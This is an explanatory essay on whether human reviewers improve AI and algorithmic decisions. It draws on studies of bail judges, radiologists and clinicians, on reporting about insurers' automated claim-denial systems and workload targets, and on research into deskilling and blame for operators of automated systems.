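*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city, where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). They overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

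These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar people. The behavior of defendants released by lenient judges could therefore help estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that no judge looked better merely by detaining more people.

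Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. The judges who did better overrode it about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them from how often they followed the algorithm.

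The stronger judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

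Agarwal and colleagues tested whether professionals know useful things that an AI does not. They gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had seen only the X-rays. The study treated the judgment of a panel of five specialists as correct. The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the panel's. The AI's estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

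To find out why, the economists modelled how the radiologists changed their minds:

log-odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before advice)

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets independent pieces of evidence be added. Someone who used both sources correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The best-fitting model gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. That mistake alone would not have made their estimates worse, because they would still have moved them in the right direction, but not far enough. But they also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. When the AI put the probability of disease between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although using the same information correctly would have lowered them.

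The AI's estimates therefore helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure. This result differs from that of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists followed the AI too readily. In that experiment, the AI gave a definite grade rather than a probability, so both results can be right.

Evidence from daily practice is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the embolisms that the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. When they diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was none. Some of the original diagnoses were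 probably false alarms. But treatment can also clear an embolism, and patients who have a second scan may not be typical, so the 54% does not measure how often the radiologists were wrong.

### The AI alone and the AI with a professional

Studies of AI assistance often compare people who have the tool with people who do not. But to find out whether the person should make the final decision, researchers need to compare people who have the tool with the AI working alone.

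In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems.

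Two of the tasks show how little we can learn from the AI's error rate alone. The AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. When people made the final decision, accuracy fell to 69% on the reviews but rose to 90% on the birds. By the formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

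These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most involved choosing from a fixed set of answers. In the few where people produced text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (0.19), though the gain was not statistically significant. Editing a draft reply might similarly help a support agent, who can keep the good parts.

Newer trials have tested doctors working with language models. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. They also report the results of *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways of combining a doctor with an AI. *Augmentation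 or erosion?* gives figures for an earlier trial with GPT-4.

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird pictures (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, two workflows (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
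| Kidney cases with GPT-5 (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the kidney trial, doctors answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 responses, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but doctors corrected only 85 of them. These figures don't give f, because they leave out the cases in which both were right from the start, but they show that accuracy was lost when doctors kept wrong answers despite correct suggestions. After a wrong suggestion, doctors changed only one of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one.

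*RareLens* (2026) describes the same pattern for rare diseases, where doctors improved with the model's help but did not match the model alone. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2026 reviews in which clinicians with language models outperformed those without them on average, though the size of the gain varied widely and publication bias was a serious risk.

Tests on written cases overstate the AI's ability, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts and removed the irrelevant ones. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. Large trials with real patients show benefits from combining AI with radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which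 AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists' overrides helped.

### Reasons to keep the override anyway

An employer might accept a slightly higher average error rate in return for protection when the tool fails badly, for instance if a tax rule changes overnight or a hospital starts treating a different kind of patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of a deployed sepsis model. Outside researchers found that it was poor at distinguishing sepsis patients from others, which routine use had not revealed.

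The formula limits this argument. With the worker from the earlier example, review adds 1.94 percentage points of error when the tool is wrong 2% of the time and removes 2.3 points when it is wrong 10% of the time. The tool would have to be in its bad state almost half the time for review to reduce errors on average. The argument is stronger if failures in the bad state are much more harmful, or so obvious that c rises sharply. A reviewer who would notice an absurd instruction to a customer may be worth having even if she adds small errors on ordinary days.

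Human review is less promising for cases that are merely rare than for cases where circumstances have changed since the model's training or the model wasn't given all the details. People often cite rare cases to defend overrides, but a model may have learned from thousands of pages about a disease that a doctor has never seen. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors working alone did worst on rare diseases, and AI help made their accuracy more even.

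The evidence for that second advantage is good. Clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, and the best judges beat the algorithm by using facts it didn't have. But most judges did worse than the algorithm even though they had access to the same kinds of facts. The advantage also shrinks whenever a vendor gives the tool the missing facts.

Accuracy does not measure the value of having a person to question about a decision. If a judge detains a defendant, the defendant can ask for reasons and appeal to someone who can change the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* contrasts a doctor's unaided judgement, for which an identified, licensed person is accountable, with algorithmic advice, where responsibility is spread among developers, employers and users.

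However, a human decision-maker may not give a real explanation. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. An employer could also appoint someone to hear complaints and reopen decisions without having a worker approve every output. The value of having a person to question is therefore a better argument for a right of appeal than for routine review, except where an appeal would come too late to undo the harm from a wrong decision.

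### Removing the person, or keeping them fairly

Where review adds errors and none of these reasons applies, the simplest remedy is to let the AI decide, though people can still handle some cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which chest X-rays should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to both, depending on the AI's estimate. Even when they assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, the calculation assigned radiologists to only 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologists did better without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own judgment, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI help.

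*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, has proposed a similar division. The AI would read the cases it was confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they were unsure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a screening system for diabetic eye disease that has already met its regulatory targets in a trial of 900 people, with no specialist rereading the images at the point of care.

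There is less evidence that dividing the work between people and AI helps than that routine review is weak. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain in those three was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues calculated their division of X-rays from experimental data, considering one disease at a time. Radiologists might also read X-rays differently if they knew they would see only the difficult cases.

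An employer may still keep the reviewer, by choice or because the law requires one. Holding the worker accountable for the errors the review creates is then hard to justify. In the example with a 2% error rate, 394 of 10,000 answers are wrong after review, compared with 200 if the tool had answered alone. An employer who disciplined the worker for all 394 would be punishing the predictable results of a procedure the employer chose. The worker could reduce the total to 200 by approving everything, but would then be accountable for 200 mistakes they had approved without reading.

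It is fair to fault the worker for spoiling an answer when the override was careless or had an improper reason, as when a judge detains someone because of an unrelated case. But even a careful person may be unable to keep f below 1%, and by Porter and colleagues' criteria it would then not be a reasonable duty. If the employer keeps the reviewer to handle unusual cases, or to give customers someone to question, the extra errors come with that benefit. The worker can reasonably be required to explain a particular override, but the employer should bear the consequences of the ordinary mistakes that come with having a reviewer.

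## How pace, pay and monitoring limit the freedom to ignore the AI

An employer that keeps a human reviewer also decides how hard it is for the reviewer to disagree with the AI. It sets the number of cases to review each day, the results that earn a bonus and the treatment of people who reject suggestions too often. A worker may be allowed to reject a suggestion and still lose time, money or even a job for doing so. If the penalties are severe enough, review becomes nominal, which means that the person approving the suggestion lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

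Much of the detailed evidence is about American health insurers, which employ nurses, therapists and doctors to help decide whether to pay for care. Journalists obtained internal documents from two of them, UnitedHealth and Cigna, and interviewed former staff. Both companies dispute the reports.

### Too little time per case

A worker who must finish 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. This is only an average, since the worker can approve some suggestions quickly and spend the time saved on others. Let T be the average time available, a the time it takes to approve a suggestion unchecked, and k the time it takes to check one properly. The share of cases the worker can check is then

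s = (T − a) / (k − a)

If approval takes 30 seconds and a proper check takes six minutes, s, the share of suggestions the worker has time to check properly, is 66/330, or 20%. Unless the worker can tell in advance which suggestions are doubtful, about four-fifths of the wrong ones will go through unexamined, however skilled the worker is. By setting the pace, the employer has limited c, the share of wrong suggestions that the worker corrects, to about 20%. Halving the caseload would raise the limit to 49%.

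In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", used by the health insurer Cigna. The software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it, and marks mismatches for denial. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to documents cited in the reporting, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute per claim.

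The cost of reviewing claims helps to explain the pace. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead it to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. On these figures, reviewing each claim individually would have cost more than denying it saved, so the saving depended on doctors not looking at the files.

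Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings and that the review happens after patients have been treated, and it denied that doctors reject claims without examining them. Alan Muney, the doctor who led PxDx's development, said that it merely identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right, careful doctors would have denied most of the same claims. But ProPublica describes a patient whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the patient's records and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. A human reviewer is supposed to add facts that the software lacks, and a doctor who sees only a mismatch between two codes cannot do that.

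### Bonuses for speed

Cigna's other reviews took minutes rather than seconds, but the company measured their pace too. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases that nurses had recommended for denial or were unsure about. Her advice came from nurses rather than software, but like a worker with a suggestion tool, she could accept a prepared answer or look into the case.

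Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors (the doctors who decide claims) a spreadsheet with figures for each of them. It listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request for approval before treatment. Day said this was the most time she was supposed to take, while Cigna said it was just the average that its doctors took. From the spreadsheet, the reporters worked out a formula for what looked like a productivity score:

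score = (number of cases × minutes allotted to each) / minutes worked

A doctor who decided 120 prior authorisations in eight hours, at four minutes each, would score 100%, while one who spent eight minutes on each would decide 60 and score 50%. The formula does not measure whether the decisions were right. It reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors listed and came close for nearly all the others, though Cigna said that it might be inaccurate.

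Suppose that accepting the nurse's recommendation takes two minutes and investigating it takes twelve. In twelve minutes, the doctor can get credit for accepting six recommendations or investigating one. In a 2019 email, Day's manager told her that case volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna told the reporters that it did not tie doctors' pay to denials or handle times.

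The two sides also disagree about whether a doctor in a hurry would approve or deny. Day and another former medical director said that denying was quicker, because the doctor could paste in wording the nurses had already written. Cigna replied that approving everything would be far quicker, since a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and sometimes a phone call. The published evidence doesn't settle this. But a bonus for speed rewards whichever answer takes less work, and a suggestion tool usually makes the answer it suggests easier to give.

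### Targets for agreement with the forecast

A speed bonus indirectly discourages workers from disagreeing with the AI, but UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reportedly had a target for agreement itself. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the company in 2023, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Several insurers that offer Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people, used naviHealth to manage the care of patients leaving hospital.

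A naviHealth case manager, typically a therapist or other clinician, entered a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities into the program nH Predict. The program compared the patient with 6 million earlier patients in a database and forecast how many days he or she would need in a nursing home. As the forecast end of the stay approached, the case manager could ask for more days or recommend that payment stop. One of the company's doctors then made the final decision.

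According to the documents, in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep their patients' total days within 3% of the total that nH Predict had forecast. In 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. One case manager had 27 patients, one of whom had a forecast of 17 days. If all 27 had the same forecast, the target would allow fewer than five extra days among them. The case manager could still ask for a longer stay for any one patient, but a single five-day extension would exceed the target unless another patient went home earlier than forecast.

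Chance alone would make this target hard to meet, even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose the time patients need typically differs from the forecast by eight days in either direction. For 27 patients, the total would typically differ from the forecast by about 42 days (8 × √27), or 9%, and a case manager would miss a 1% target nearly half the time by chance. For 500 patients, the typical difference would still be about 2%. It would fall well below 1% only across many thousands of patients. A target that makes sense for checking a forecast across a whole company can therefore be unreasonable for one employee, who can meet it reliably only by moving patients' discharge dates towards the forecast.

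A UnitedHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, was based on company-wide data and did not apply to the care of individual patients. The company also said that it did not use the tool to deny care, and that medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's coverage rules. But one document that Ross and Herman describe listed the target among a case manager's performance goals, and former case managers said that supervisors focused on it intensely.

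Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding what patients would need, and objected only to how managers applied it. They said the forecast changed from a guide to a target date after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

A doctor's final decision did not necessarily make up for this. In 2021, case managers complained that naviHealth's doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip, against the case managers' recommendations. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, that doctor may have decided cases while knowing less about them than the case managers, who lacked the authority to decide. NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read all of a patient's documents.

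### Extra work for those who disagree

Employers can also make it harder to reject a suggestion by requiring an explanation only from workers who do so. At naviHealth, according to former staff, employees who tried to extend care past the forecast date had to justify it to supervisors, and those who did so repeatedly faced questions about whether they needed retraining. When a patient appealed, which usually added several days to the stay, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong.

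A NaviHealth training document gave case managers replies to use when a nursing home objected to a discharge. They were to say that the forecast was based on similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The replies still left the nursing home to prove the forecast wrong, without requiring anyone to show that it was right for that patient.

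At 96 seconds per case, a worker who spends ten minutes justifying an override loses the time for more than six other cases. An employer can reasonably ask for reasons, since accountability requires explanation. But if workers have to explain only their overrides, the employer will have no explanation for the cases where they wrongly accepted the AI's suggestion, which are the decisions it most needs to understand.

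Some hospitals require a second person's consent to override an automated alert. Lisa Bannon (2023), in the Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, described a cancer nurse whose patient had set off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse was sure the alert was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was mistaken, so she took the blood sample the protocol required.

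*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Matthew Perrone, Associated Press, 2025) describes a later case that could have ended worse. A Nevada hospital's system had also flagged a patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. An emergency nurse realised that the patient was on dialysis, so too much fluid could be dangerous. A supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the plan changed only when a doctor stepped in. These individual accounts cannot show how often this happens, but in both the nurse had noticed the problem, so better training in spotting the software's errors would not have helped.

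### Fear of discipline

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, and the company had put her on a performance plan before firing her. Her dismissal therefore doesn't prove that naviHealth fired people for disagreeing with nH Predict. But colleagues who knew that the length-of-stay goal was among the reasons would have had cause to hesitate before asking for more days.

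Day's case shows how disciplining workers for slowness can punish them for being careful. She told Rucker and Armstrong that she had found serious mistakes in files from nurses, including a recommendation to refuse a neck ultrasound for a patient with a hip injury. In October 2020, Cigna required her to raise her productivity score to at least 70% and warned that it might dismiss her if she failed. When she asked how often patients won appeals against medical directors' decisions, nobody would tell her. She refused to change how she worked, and retired in 2022. Cigna called her a "disgruntled former employee" and said the plan was meant to help her meet basic standards. It also said it did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations.

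Refusing a suggestion has an immediate downside for the worker, while a wrong approval may never come to light. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that about 0.2% of patients appealed against denials based on nH Predict. If workers are penalised for a wrong denial only when the patient appeals, a 0.2% appeal rate means a penalty in one case out of 500. Even for a worker who was certain that the suggestion was wrong, the penalty would have to be 500 times as large as the downside of refusing before self-interest alone favoured refusing, or 20 times as large at Cigna's 5%.

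Day's refusal shows that people do not act only from self-interest. But an employer that relies on staff to resist their own incentives will get good review only from the most stubborn. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that when workers have productivity targets and the software is usually helpful, relying on it becomes rational, not merely a mental lapse. People in the automation bias experiments failed to look at evidence in front of them, but a worker under these pressures can recognise an error and still have good reason to let it through.

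### The lawsuits

Patients have sued both insurers in class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group. They did not sue the case managers or doctors who handled their claims.

The case against UnitedHealth began in November 2023. The company told Healthcare Dive that the suit had no merit and that it did not use nH Predict to decide coverage. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the surviving claims concern the terms of the company's insurance plans, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court may therefore have to consider whether a doctor who approves a forecast has made a decision. The patients argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they would not have paid as much for their insurance had they known about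 nH Predict.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the patients' requests for six of seven categories of documents, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. These documents might show how managers used the targets. On 1 September, Magistrate Judge Elkins let UnitedHealth add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. In her *Scheduling Order* of May 2026, she had written that the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but in September she asked both sides to propose extensions to the remaining deadlines.

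In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case against Cigna proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the six named patients, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He allowed them to try again. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the patients argue that Cigna's policies falsely promised that a medical director would judge whether care was necessary. Cigna says the suit is based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

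By August 2026, two named patients remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent a larger group. The trial date was 30 November 2027. Neither court has yet decided whether review by the company's doctors was genuine.

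### Two readings of a low override rate

A 1% rejection rate is compatible with both an employer's conclusion that the AI's advice is good and a critic's conclusion that staff are afraid or too busy to refuse it.

From 2014, a computer program sorted unemployed people in Poland into three profiles, which determined the help that a job centre could offer them. Clerks could change a person's profile, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, found that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. *Automating Society* (2019), a report by the research group AlgorithmWatch, attributes this to the clerks' lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the program was objective.

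The first two reasons support the critic's reading. The third could support either reading, since clerks might trust a program because it is usually right or because they have never had a chance to see it fail. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 without settling this question. It did so because the government had set out the data it collected in a ministerial regulation rather than an act of parliament. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

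Approval rates are also high where no employer sets a target. Coding assistants that can act on their own often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic (2026) reported that users of its assistant approved 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many of the requests are for harmless steps, so even a careful user would approve most of them.

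Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the assistant work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. An approval rate would not capture this change, and neither it nor the interruption rate measures whether users stopped the steps that mattered.

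Workers may rarely override an AI because its advice is good or because refusing it puts them at a disadvantage. To find out which, an employer has to check the suggestions that workers accepted. Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 suggestions and override 100 of them, a rate of 1%. In the first office, the AI makes 100 mistakes and the staff catch them all. In the second, it makes 1,000 and the staff catch 100. If independent experts with enough time rechecked a random sample of 500 accepted suggestions from each office, they would expect to find no errors in the first and about 45 in the second.

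The sample must be random, because appealed denials are not representative. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. By the lawsuit's figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the 9,980 denials that were not appealed were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be well below 90%, but the reversals do not show that it is low.

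Rechecking shows whether workers accepted wrong suggestions, but not why. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and kept quiet. Changes in how hard it is to refuse can help separate these explanations. For example, naviHealth narrowed its target from 3% to 1%. If requests for longer stays then fell, while the patients were similar and the program was unchanged, that would suggest the target was suppressing disagreement. A better test would tighten the target in some offices before others. An employer could also check whether workers override the AI less often as they approach a monthly limit, since there is no reason for the quality of the advice to vary with the time of the month.

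Companies already hold much of this information. NaviHealth logged and audited case managers' conversations with patients, and Cigna counted its doctors' decisions each month. It would be especially useful to have records of how long workers looked at each case, which documents they opened and which requests managers turned down. If naviHealth's records showed only the final decision, a case manager who asked for more days would appear to have agreed with the forecast whenever a doctor refused the request.

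### Loss of skill

Workers may also override the AI less often because they lose the ability to judge its suggestions. Someone who has relied on a tool for years may practise the underlying task less, take longer to check an answer and miss more errors. The employer might then mistake the falling override rate for a sign that the tool has improved.

The best evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months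 after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The doctors were experienced, and a drop of six percentage points could mean missed cancers later. But the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and a heavier workload could have made doctors less thorough even if their skills were unchanged. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to flag something.

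Spatola reports from his own related research that, over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers instead of helping them to think. When these systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

By contrast, the support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem to have learned from their tool, at least how to work faster. This may be because an agent can learn something from a draft reply and reuse it in the next chat, while a doctor learns little about how to search from a highlighted spot on a screen.

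An employer can test whether workers are losing skill by having them handle some cases without the tool and comparing their results over time. An employer that introduced the tool to save time may be reluctant to spend working hours on this. Without such a test, workers whose judgement has declined may not know it, and may go on approving suggestions believing that they have checked them.

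## Whether the worker deserves the blame

By the criteria of Porter and colleagues, a worker who causes harm by approving a wrong suggestion deserves blame only if they had enough control and knowledge and fell short of what others could fairly expect. Pressure at work can reduce both, but people often blame the worker anyway.

### The person nearest the accident

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compared the human operators of automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision and so protects the people inside. When an automated system fails, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

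One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Cooling water was draining through a valve that had jammed open, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Headlines blamed human error, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

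Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Lowering the nose would have saved the aircraft. But two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft rather than controlling them. The stall warning also stopped when the wings' angle to the airflow became extreme, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news reports led with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

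Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. People usually pick a scapegoat after something has gone wrong, and may know that others are at fault, whereas a crumple zone can exist before any accident and without anyone acting dishonestly. American regulations, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

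Any company that uses a suggestion tool can apply the same reasoning. If its policy calls the tool's output "only a suggestion" and says that staff are responsible for what they send, the company can treat accepting a wrong suggestion as the worker's failure rather than the tool's.

Operators do not always take the blame for an accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes. It probably also matters whether the operator appears to have been able to prevent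 the harm, as a worker who was free to ignore a suggestion always does.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also studied how the American public and press assign blame, not legal liability. The operators in her cases were not blameless. She accepts that those at Three Mile Island made the accident worse and that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover.

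Blame can also shift away from the operator later. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over Flight 447. The court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The official accident report had focused mainly on the pilots, while prosecutors concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, and both said they would appeal the conviction to France's highest court. Daniele Lamy, whose son died in the crash, said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots. It came 17 years after their deaths, following a deep-sea search and two trials,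 and few people would investigate a wrong payroll answer or a refused blood test for that long.

### When nobody seems to deserve it

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias feared that there would be harms for which nobody deserved blame, whereas Elish describes people who take blame they do not deserve. He began with the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can do this, and so can an operator who has proper instructions. But a machine that learns changes its own rules as it runs. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, then on this view neither deserves the blame.

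Letting a person decide whether each suggestion takes effect fills this gap only if that person has the time and information to judge the suggestion. Otherwise the review is nominal, and the person deserves the blame no more than the maker does. The two worries are connected, because an organisation that cannot say who is at fault has a strong reason to blame whoever pressed the button.

Matthias's argument is less convincing for a tool that makes mistakes at a steady rate. The vendor may be unable to predict which suggestion will be wrong, but it can measure that 2% are, and the employer can work out whether its staff have time to catch them. If a restaurant owner knows the fridge is failing and does nothing, people blame the owner for the food poisoning that follows, even though nobody could have predicted which customer would fall ill. The responsibility gap is more serious when a tool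 fails in a way that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

### One worker in two offices

To decide whether a particular worker had enough control and knowledge, it helps to divide those conditions further. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what results from it.
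- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

The first three together make a person morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues summarise the theory as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

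In an invented example, Nina works for a city that pays housing benefit. An AI tool recommends stopping a family's payments because it has counted a single insurance payout as monthly pay, which puts their income over the limit. A letter in the family's file explains the payout, but Nina approves the recommendation, and the family falls behind on the rent.

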